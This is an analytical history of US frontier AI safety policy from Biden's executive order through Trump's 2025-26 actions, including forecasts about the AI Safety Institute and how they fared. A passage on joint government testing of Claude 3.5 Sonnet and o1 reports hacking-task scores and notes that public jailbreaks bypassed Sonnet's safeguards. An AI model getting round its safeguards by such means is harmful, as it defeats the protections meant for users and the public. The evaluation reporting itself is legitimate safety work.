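The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun using the Defense Production Act to collect information from developers. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to formalise this reporting and require it every quarter from companies above the thresholds. The bureau estimated that the rule would affect between zero and 15 companies. It took comments until 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and never issued a final rule. The cloud rule, which Commerce had proposed in January 2024, was also unfinished when Biden left office.

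### The AI Safety Institute

The executive order gave NIST its testing tasks but did not create a new body to carry them out. The Department of Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute two days later, at Biden's direction, while Harris was in London for the British government's AI safety summit.

Funding came more slowly. In March 2024, Congress passed a fiscal 2024 appropriations act that included "up to $10 million" for the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, had requested the money in a joint letter, from the Office of Senator Todd Young, for uses including staff, testing environments and joint research. But Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 per cent in the same year, according to Americans for Responsible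 Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), and NIST was already struggling to maintain its buildings.

Biden asked for much more in his next budget. IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal* put the request at $65 million for Commerce to carry out the order, including money for the institute. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) urged appropriators to fully fund NIST's $47.7 million request for AI research, standards and testing. Congress passed stopgap bills instead, and the increase had not arrived by January 2025.

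Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy aide, became the institute's first director in February 2024. In April Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human preferences, and later founded a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities. He had said publicly that AI might well cause a catastrophe, so his appointment put someone who took loss of control seriously in charge of technical work.

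On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In return, the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the agreements as building on the executive order and the voluntary commitments. No other developer had announced a similar agreement with the institute by the time Biden left office.

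The two institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their second in December, on OpenAI's o1. They asked the models questions, ran them as agents with software tools, and had experts probe them by hand. They compared the scores with those of other recent models. The table combines figures from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

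| Test (and which institute ran it) | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

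Neither model seemed to be a dangerous advance. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 hacking challenges, about the same as the best comparison model, which solved 14. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that none of the other models solved. Its testers had to work around faults in how it called tools, and they thought a better-tuned version might do better.

In November the institutes tested four models, the best of which scored 36 per cent on the British apprentice tasks. In December the same four served as the comparison group for o1, and their best score on those tasks rose to 46. On the machine-learning tasks, their best score fell from 57 to 49. Presumably the testers had changed their methods between the two rounds. These changes of eight to ten points in a month were about as large as the gaps between models, and NIST rightly called both sets of findings preliminary.

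When the American testers gave Sonnet bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat human experts on biology research questions. Without the software, it had mostly fallen well short of them. Testing a model alone can therefore understate what someone could do with it. The testers also found that publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering forbidden requests) got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases. They shared their findings with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October.

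Experts from the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped test o1. Their help was a real gain in federal capacity for an office with $10 million. So was the network of foreign safety institutes that the Commerce Department announced, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Loss of control got less attention. Neither joint test covered it separately, although the tests of how well a model could do AI research bear on it indirectly.

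### The national security memorandum of October 2024

Biden's order called for a memorandum on AI and national security within 270 days. He signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, about three months late and twelve days before the election.

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact in government for developers who wanted their models tested. It required the institute to seek, within 180 days, voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. The institute published results for two by 18 December, though it had tested the first before Biden signed the memorandum. The NSA was to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The NSA's role in Trump's June 2026 order therefore had a precedent under Biden, although in 2024 a civilian office dealt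 with the companies.

Much of the memorandum was about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI faster, keeping ahead of China, and protecting American developers from spies. By the end of his term, Biden was arguing for frontier testing on national security as well as safety grounds.

### The critics and the replies

House Republicans held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI". The legal complaint was that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to secure military supplies, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise a commercial technology in peacetime. Defenders answered that the act expressly lets the president collect information about the industrial base, that Commerce had surveyed industries under it for decades, and that AI plainly mattered to defence. The defenders have the stronger case for a survey, but it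 is less clear that the act could support a permanent requirement for companies without defence contracts to report every quarter. No court ruled on the question.

Scientists also criticised the threshold. Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between training computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data and methods let developers get more out of the same computation. o1 made the problem worse because it gained much of its ability by spending more computation on each answer, while the order counted only training. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate training computation in advance, it is hard to fake, and regulators can then examine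 the few models that cross the threshold. The order used the threshold this way, since crossing it only triggered a report. The threshold still needed regular updating, which the order required but a distracted or hostile administration could neglect.

Critics also charged that the programme slowed innovation. A retrospective in Pirate Wires complained that under Biden safety always came first and that policy to secure the American lead took a long time. The dates don't fit that complaint well, because his first big restriction on China's access to advanced chips came a year before the executive order. The Hill reported from London that Harris rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and innovation, but that slogan didn't address whether the programme slowed innovation.

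The cost of reporting was small for developers of general models compared with the cost of training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $140 million, assuming a developer rented H100 chips at $2 an hour and ran them at 40 per cent of their maximum. The same calculation gives about $140,000 for the biological threshold, which a university laboratory could afford. The critics had a stronger case there, but the risk that the lower threshold addressed, that a specialised model could help someone design a pathogen, does not depend on the developer's budget.

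### Why a successor could undo it

Biden had been asking Congress for legislation since July 2023, and for a while a law looked possible. In May of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, hosted nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg came to the first. When Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, they all raised their hands. One of the last two forums was on "doomsday scenarios".

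Congress passed no law on frontier safety in this period, despite agreement that government should have some role. In May 2024 Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published a roadmap that endorsed at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, the figure that the National Security Commission on AI had proposed in 2021. They left Senate committees to decide what to require of frontier developers. The Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024 and the House Science Committee in September each advanced a bill to write the AI Safety Institute, or something like it, into law. Neither bill reached a vote of the full chamber before that Congress ended in January 2025.

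Biden's programme therefore rested on the order and the memorandum, both presidential documents which a successor could revoke, and on voluntary cooperation from companies. Commerce had not finished its reporting rule, so the reporting duty still depended on the order. A final rule might have outlasted the order for a time, because a successor would have had to repeal it through a formal process, but the Defense Production Act powers behind it were due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed them. A new commerce secretary could reorganise the institute without outside approval, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary on both sides. Trump's replacement order of January 2025, in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

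The institute had little basis in statute beyond a line in the 2024 appropriations act, which provided "up to" $10 million, so a commerce secretary could spend less.

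## What was predicted for the 2025 transition and what happened

The handover from Biden to Trump on 20 January 2025 is the only change of president since the federal government took up frontier AI safety, so it is the only real test of how well people can predict the effect of such a change. Many people made forecasts beforehand, and a few gave probabilities. Nearly all of them correctly predicted the end of Biden's executive order, but they disagreed about what would happen to the AI Safety Institute. Some hoped that Elon Musk would keep safety on the agenda, but he did not.

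### The pledge to repeal Biden's order

Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, according to The Washington Times (2024). Biden had signed it about a month earlier. Republican delegates adopted the promise as party policy on 15 July 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. They objected that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and called instead for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

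This pledge was the platform's only commitment on AI (Euronews, 2024). It left open what would happen to the AI Safety Institute, the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, or the tests for weapons risks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, saw the pledge as a backlash against a president who had tried to make AI law by decree (quoted in R Street Institute, *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*). The pledge carried little political risk for Trump, since AI was not yet a top concern for voters, according to Fortune (2024).

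Forecasters expected Trump to repeal Biden's 2023 AI safety order, as he had said he would. Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* collects about 20 statements on the question. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected repeal on the first day. The law firm Mintz, in *AI Under a Second Trump Administration* (2024), called repeal of most or all of the order likely, possibly as early as the first day. Six days before the revocation, another law firm, Skadden, said only that Trump "may repeal some or all" of the order. One commentator in the collection doubted that the administration could eliminate the order "whole cloth", but that entry is dated a week after the revocation.

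The forecasting site Metaculus had opened a question on the order in January 2024. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) shows 30 forecasters giving an 88.5 per cent chance that a president would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028. The question did not depend on who won the election, which makes the number less impressive than it looks. Suppose Trump had an even chance of winning and was certain to repeal the order if he did. Then

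0.885 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × p

and p, the chance that his opponent would revoke or amend it, comes out at 0.77. That is high for a Democrat who had served as Biden's vice president, though she might have amended the order to update its thresholds. More likely, many of the 30 made or changed their forecasts once they knew who had won.

Metaculus also asked whether developers would still have to report on their largest training runs at the end of 2025 if Trump won. To count, the requirement had to cover every company training a model above the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the rules copied in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*. A copy of Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* from 27 January 2025 shows a forecast of 29 per cent. The order was no longer in force by then,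 so a new requirement would have had to come from Congress or the Commerce Department.

### Disagreement about the AI Safety Institute

In Goldman's *Think Donald Trump's AI policy plans are predictable?* (2024), three days after the election, Adam Aft of the law firm Baker McKenzie named the institute among the parts of Biden's programme most likely to be scrapped. Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought that Trump's side almost certainly saw it as an obstacle to innovation. Hammond disagreed, saying in TIME's *What Donald Trump's Win Means For AI* that most Republicans supported the institute and saw it as an extension of American leadership in AI. He added that he would not be surprised if Trump kept or even expanded the national security provisions of Biden's order.

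The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that lobbied for safety legislation, was more pessimistic in its 7 November memo, *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). It warned that repeal could disrupt or end the institute's testing of models before release, leaving companies to regulate themselves, and that states would step in where the federal government withdrew.

The institute's supporters worried about its future. More than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to protect it by statute before the end of 2024, according to Clifford Chance's *AI Pulse Check* (2024). Columbia Journalism Review doubted that the pending bills would do well in a Republican Congress, and they lapsed in January 2025.

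The Commerce Department had set up the institute, so a commerce secretary could keep it even if Biden's order was revoked. Many of the pessimists assumed that the institute would fall with the order. Robert Cousineau, a LessWrong user, bet after the revocation that it would close, then noticed that it depended less on the order than he had thought. He sold his shares at a modest profit and tentatively predicted a reorganisation instead. His second forecast was one of the best anyone made, though he had the advantage of making it after Trump took office.

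In September 2024, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, put the chance that Congress would increase the US AI Safety Institute's funding for fiscal 2026 at 34 per cent if Trump won (Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase*).

### Hopes for Musk, Ivanka Trump and the China hawks

Musk had warned about runaway AI for a decade and had supported California's frontier safety bill, which the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. He had also given more than $100 million to help elect Trump. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thought Musk's influence could lead to stronger safety standards. In *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (Davies, 2024), Tegmark said that repealing Biden's order would matter little because it was "quite weak regulation", and that much would depend on whether Trump listened to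 Musk or to opponents of regulation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and also advised Musk's company xAI, expected things to go well if Musk was making the suggestions.

A few days later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #44* listed other people around Trump who had expressed concern. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the nominee for health secretary, wanted treaties to protect humanity from AI. Tulsi Gabbard, the choice for director of national intelligence, compared AI weapons to a nuclear arms race that nobody could win. Mike Waltz, a China hawk and Trump's pick for national security adviser, had called for "some regulatory structure" before AI capabilities broke out. The newsletter also mentioned a post about artificial general intelligence by Ivanka Trump, the president-elect's daughter, which the Center for AI Policy had cited as a sign of bipartisan agreement.

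Her post was a weak reason for optimism. She had recommended *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He takes loss of control seriously but also argues that the US must reach superintelligence before China. A politician could agree with all of it and conclude that the country should speed up. The hopes placed in Waltz were weak for a similar reason, since a China hawk may want to guard model weights and restrict chip exports without wanting to slow American developers.

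Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) was more careful. Musk feared catastrophe, but he was also campaigning against "woke" AI and running a competitor to OpenAI. Filters that stop a model from helping with a nuclear weapon look much like the filters he and his allies called censorship.

Dean Ball, a researcher then at George Mason University, made the most developed case that Republicans might do better than Democrats on AI safety, in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. He argued that Biden's officials had tied catastrophic risk to bias, the environment and labour, which persuaded many Republicans that safety was a progressive cause. He said a Republican administration could hire good scientists and let them study the few severe risks. Ball stressed that this was an opportunity rather than a prediction, and he thought seizing it would take effort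 and compromise from a safety movement that mostly sympathized with the left.

In December the Effective Institutions Project, a nonprofit that advises on improving government, rated the overall outlook 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, because Trump's proposed appointments suggested at least some concern about unrestrained development. A score of 1 meant the worst case it thought plausible, an arms race with China and no protection against misuse or loss of control. A score of 9 meant the best plausible case, in which the administration kept the parts of Biden's order on accidents and misuse, Congress funded the institute, and the government audited leading models before release. The project reserved 0 and 10 for more extreme outcomes.

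### The first months

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January as part of a longer order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (law firm Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). The same day, he stopped agencies from proposing new rules or finishing old ones until his appointees had reviewed them. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, work that agencies had already completed under Biden's order would probably survive, but unfinished work was more vulnerable. The freeze applied to Commerce's reporting rule, which was still unfinished.

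Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it directed officials to write an AI action plan, review what agencies had done under Biden's order, and suspend or revise anything that conflicted with the new policy. It also called for AI systems to be free from ideological bias. It did not assign any agency work on weapons, hacking or loss of control. Eric Gastfriend, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that the order was "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

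On 11 February Vice President JD Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the safety summit that Britain had hosted in 2023. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it took off, and suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors.

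The US and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which about 60 countries, including China, accepted. The refusal is weaker evidence of lost interest in severe risks than the speech, because the statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the British government complained that it dealt too little with national security. The administration also sent no one from the AI Safety Institute to Paris (Axios, 2025), which is stronger evidence than the refusal.

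The institute was already losing people. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February and later joined Anthropic. On 19 February news broke that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Lawfare gave the planned number as 497, all on probation, which meant they were recent hires and easy to fire. That was about one in seven NIST employees, but the institute was more exposed because it was a year old and much of its staff was new. Fortune (2025) concluded that the institute was "effectively done for anyway".

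By then Trump had filled the main AI jobs in the White House, naming David Sacks in December as adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, Michael Kratsios as director of the science office and Sriram Krishnan as senior policy adviser on AI. Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned hard against AI regulation. Kratsios came from the circle of Peter Thiel, who was also sceptical of regulation. The newsletter Transformer called the appointments close to a worst case for AI safety. Musk had apparently not posted about AI policy since the election, and was busy cutting the federal workforce with his "efficiency" team, DOGE.

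The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable reasoning model on 20 January, which strengthened the focus on competitiveness. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent a week later as investors took notice. DeepSeek may have added to the emphasis on competitiveness in Vance's speech, but it can't explain the revocation, because Trump had signed both orders before the shares fell and had promised the first more than a year earlier.

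### How the forecasts fared

| Forecast | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump repeals the order on his first day | Hammond, in Improve the News | Correct |
| Developers must still report large training runs at the end of 2025 (29%) | Metaculus | The duty lapsed with the order |
| The administration closes the institute | Aft, in Goldman | It renamed the institute in June 2025 |
| The institute gets more money for 2026 (34%) | Manifold | Apparently not: $10 million a year in late 2026 |
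| Musk's influence leads to stronger standards | Tegmark, in Davies | No sign of it |
| Trump keeps or expands the order's national security provisions | Hammond, in TIME | Not in January 2025; partly in June 2026 |
| States act as Washington withdraws | Center for AI Policy | California passed a frontier safety law in September 2025 |

The Brier score is a common way to grade probability forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

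- Order revoked or amended: (0.885 − 1)² ≈ 0.013
- Reporting duty remains: (0.292 − 0)² ≈ 0.085
- More money for the institute: (0.34 − 0)² ≈ 0.116

All three forecasts were more accurate than a coin toss. But the questions had 30, 34 and nine participants, and at least the second forecast drew on news from after the inauguration. Forecasters also seem to have been slow to take account of what that news implied. In a later round in November 2025, Metaculus (2025) still showed a 15 per cent chance that the reporting duty would be in place two months later, although the order behind it had been revoked nine months earlier.

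Forecasts of the general direction of policy also did well. Brookings' *AI policy directions in the new Trump administration* (2024) expected lighter regulation and more attention to competition with China, and both happened in 2025. The Effective Institutions Project's 6 out of 10 looked too high by spring 2025. The institute still existed, as in the project's best case, but the administration had kept none of the order's duties on developers, and the appointments that had encouraged the project had gone mostly to people who dismissed safety concerns.

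Trump's campaign promise accurately predicted what would happen to Biden's executive order on AI. He could keep it with one signature, at no cost to the budget and without a vote in Congress, and he had given a date. He fulfilled the second half of the promise, to ban the use of AI for censorship on day one, less directly, with a general order against federal censorship on 20 January and the clause on ideological bias three days later. The platform mentioned only free speech and human flourishing as the basis for a policy to replace Biden's. A draft order by Trump's advisers, which The New York Review of Books mentioned in 2024, was a better clue. It called for an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and Order 14179 contained much the same idea.

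Appointments were a better guide than the platform to how officials would treat the issues it left out. Vance had dismissed warnings about AI risk as an industry ploy well before the election, and he repeated the argument in Paris. Goldman's article of 8 November had named Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen among the people likely to advise Trump. The optimists relied on sympathetic remarks by people who mostly never got responsibility for AI. Waltz was the exception, since a national security adviser has a real say in AI policy, but he lost the job on 1 May.

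None of these forecasters foresaw that the most serious threat to the institute in early 2025 would come from a government-wide purge of recent hires, or that Musk, whom many of them were counting on to protect such work, would lead the team behind the cuts. The purge had nothing to do with AI policy. The institute was an easy place to cut because it was small and full of new staff, so a forecast based only on the president's views on AI would have missed the threat.

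### Whether attention fell or changed its name

Two Manifold markets on the institute's fate resolved in opposite ways. Moderators resolved *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?* as yes in June 2025, after the renaming. They resolved *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety* as no the following January, because the new centre looked like a restructured version of the institute. At some point after the renaming, traders were still pricing the shutdown question at 48 per cent. By then they agreed on the facts and were betting on how a moderator would interpret the question's wording.

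The case that attention fell rests on senior officials' actions. They ended the only binding duty on frontier developers and gave agencies no new tasks on severe risks. They excluded the institute's staff from the delegation to the Paris AI summit and left them waiting to hear whether they would be fired. In July, Fortune (2025) judged that enthusiasts for rapid development had almost entirely displaced the people who had worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden.

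The other reading is that much of the centre's work continued. Its new mission kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force when the administration signed up other developers in 2026. One trader reported that an acquaintance on a standards committee there was still meeting and working as before, though an anonymous comment on a betting site is weak evidence. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025 and continued testing models. The narrower list of risks under Trump is roughly what Ball had hoped for, except that it omits loss of control.

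The first reading fits the first half of 2025 better, since none of the six measures of federal attention rose. Presidential orders on severe risks fell to zero, as did binding duties, and the institute lost its director. Its budget stayed small, its formal access to models didn't change, and no bill on its future became law. But attention fell most in the White House and least among the people who ran tests, so the administration still had a testing centre and working relationships with two leading developers when Mythos alarmed it in 2026.

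The national security work is harder to judge from outside. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the October 2024 memorandum as the fullest account of American policy on the subject up to then. Trump did not revoke it on 20 January, but he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's security memoranda. Some of the testing the memorandum called for continued. The Energy Department had begun checking in 2024 whether Anthropic's models would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and Axios questioned that November whether the work would survive the repeal of Biden's order. It survived, and in August 2025 Anthropic and the department's nuclear security agency announced a tool they had built together to detect dangerous nuclear questions.

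## Competitiveness first, from spring 2025 to March 2026

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the full strategy that Trump's January order on AI had promised. It has "Winning the Race" on its cover and appeared under the names of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was then secretary of state and acting national security adviser. For the next eight months officials justified most of their big decisions on AI by the need to win that race. But they and their allies disagreed about how to win it, most of all about whether to sell advanced chips to China.

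### The AI Action Plan and its quieter passages

Much of the plan is about removing rules. It directed agencies to find and repeal regulations that hinder AI, and the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden. The White House budget office was to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws, although the plan also promised not to interfere with "prudent" ones. Abroad, the Commerce Department would assemble packages of American chips, models and software for allies, who might otherwise buy from China. Trump signed three orders alongside the plan, none of them about severe risks. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), they covered ideological neutrality in the models agencies buy, faster approval of data centres, and the export programme.

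The plan addressed such risks mostly in its last few pages. It said the most powerful models might soon create new dangers in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It directed the testing centre to evaluate frontier models with their developers, and directed agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. The reasoning was consistent with the focus on competition. America had the best models, so any dangers in them would probably appear later in its adversaries' models.

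The plan went further than Biden had on biosecurity. Recipients of federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened both the sequences and the customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on the suppliers' assurances. Suppliers would also get a way to warn one another about suspicious customers.

Another passage acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. Its reason was that the armed forces can't rely on systems they can't predict. NIST was to help incident response teams prepare for failures of AI systems, and CISA was to add AI to its incident response playbooks.

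In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI put the passage on testing first among the plan's promising parts, but added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. The best public check is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which audited all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found a completed public result for 7, partial results for 54 and work in progress on 9. It could not verify the remaining 33.

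| Subject | What the plan proposed | Record by August 2026, according to the Wilson Center |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Take a state's AI rules into account in funding | An executive order and a Justice Department task force |
| Exports | Packages of American AI for allies | 78 applications, but no package publicly chosen |
| Frontier models | Tests for cyber and weapons risks | Under way, with several published evaluations |
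| Biosecurity | Enforced DNA screening and shared warnings | Neither new mechanism found |
| Interpretability | A research programme led by DARPA | Not discussed |
| Incident response | AI in response plans and playbooks | Not discussed |

The passages on the last four subjects and a chapter on the science of evaluation contain 18 of the 103 recommendations, more than the plan's reputation would suggest. But none of the 18 imposed a duty on companies that build frontier models. The only real requirement, on DNA orders, would have applied mainly to researchers and their suppliers, and the auditors found no sign of it.

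The audit also makes the period before Mythos look better than it was, because it includes work done afterwards. It names evaluations of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and GLM-5.2 did not come out until June 2026. Testing Chinese models helps the US compete with China at least as much as it helps safety, since a poor result gives buyers a reason to choose American models.

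### How far the language matched the action

Biden's order had put safety and security first. In the Action Plan, the word "safety" appears once, as part of "safety-critical", while "race" appears eight times, counting the cover and the space race. The December 2025 order on state laws also contains "safety" once, in an exemption for child protection. These word counts are crude and miss the plan's many references to risk and security, but they show how thoroughly the administration had dropped Biden's vocabulary.

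The change of language matched the government's policy on developers' duties, which had lapsed in January and were not restored. But the government was still looking for dangerous capabilities. The centre kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the plan gave it more work than the January order had.

### Investors, China hawks and populists

Three loose groups on the right competed for influence over AI policy. The technology investors around Sacks held most of the White House AI jobs. They wanted few rules at home and wide sales of American technology abroad. Sacks argued that cutting off chip sales to China altogether would give Huawei a protected market and speed up Chinese efforts to replace American hardware. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made much the same case to Trump in person.

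The China hawks drew the opposite conclusion from the same race. China was short of advanced chips, so they thought every chip sold there would help train a competing model or equip the Chinese army. The best-known hawks were in Congress, including John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana. The hawks had lost influence in the White House in May 2025, when Mike Waltz left and the administration dismissed dozens of staff from the National Security Council.

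The populists distrusted the technology companies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked them on his podcast over jobs and the power of a few billionaires, and in October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have made developers submit their most advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, whereas Biden's order had required only reports. Companies that deployed a model without taking part would have been fined at least $1 million a day. The bill did not pass, but it was the most demanding frontier safety proposal from a Republican in 2025, and it came from the wing of the party most hostile to Silicon Valley.

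These groups overlapped. Hawley was also a China hawk, and Rubio, who had been one in the Senate, signed the investors' plan. What each group won depended a good deal on who made the decision.

### Selling chips to China

Trump could decide on chip exports without Congress, and his administration changed course several times.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden rule, due to take effect that month, that would have divided the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The investors had disliked it because it limited sales to friendly countries. The administration was at first stricter than Biden towards China. In April it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay just within Biden's limits, and Nvidia announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July, after Huang had met Trump, Nvidia said that the government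 would grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed a deal under which Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The Action Plan came out nine days after Nvidia announced the July reversal. It described denying adversaries access to advanced computing as a matter of national security, and proposed checking where chips ended up and closing loopholes in controls on chipmaking equipment.

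On 8 December Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200's peak computing speed is more than six times the H20's. In January 2026 Commerce changed its licensing policy to match. Hawks in Congress had tried to prevent such sales with a bill by Banks that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text in December.

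These decisions suggest that Nvidia and the investors had more influence on Trump than the hawks did, but trade probably mattered too. China had restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the H20 decision to the deal that restored those exports.

The Wilson Center nevertheless concluded in August 2026 that the administration had yet to make major revisions to Biden's chip controls. This is defensible if it refers to the framework of restrictions, most of which was still in place, but it understates how much a president can change by deciding which licences to grant. A successor could likewise change frontier safety policy without repealing any rules, simply by not applying them.

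### The fight over state laws

The investors had less success in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that developers sell the same model in every state, and that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups more than large companies. Opponents answered that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state ones.

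In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general objected, and Bannon campaigned against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians' voices from imitation, agreed to a five-year version with Cruz but withdrew her support a day later. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against the amendment.

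Opposition was weaker than the count suggests. Cruz voted with the majority after his deal collapsed, and many Republicans who voted to remove the clause still wanted a national standard. Many objections concerned children, artists and states' rights, and severe risks came up less often. Still, the vote showed that populists, governors and Democrats could together stop something the White House and much of the industry wanted. Congressional leaders tried to add a similar ban to the defence bill in late 2025, but that failed too.

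On 11 December Trump acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to list the laws it considered "onerous". States with laws on that list would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Sacks's office had a role in every part of the plan, from choosing which laws to challenge to drafting a bill for Congress.

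The order relied on lawsuits and money and did not itself override any state law, which a president cannot do by decree. Its exemptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, which look like concessions to the coalition that had won in July, apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

The order did not exempt state laws on frontier safety. Commerce was to look for laws that forced developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, and California's new frontier law works largely by requiring disclosure. Under the order, the Federal Communications Commission was also to consider a federal disclosure standard that would replace state ones. Such a standard could in principle have become the first federal duty on frontier developers since Biden's, but the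 order did not specify what they should disclose.

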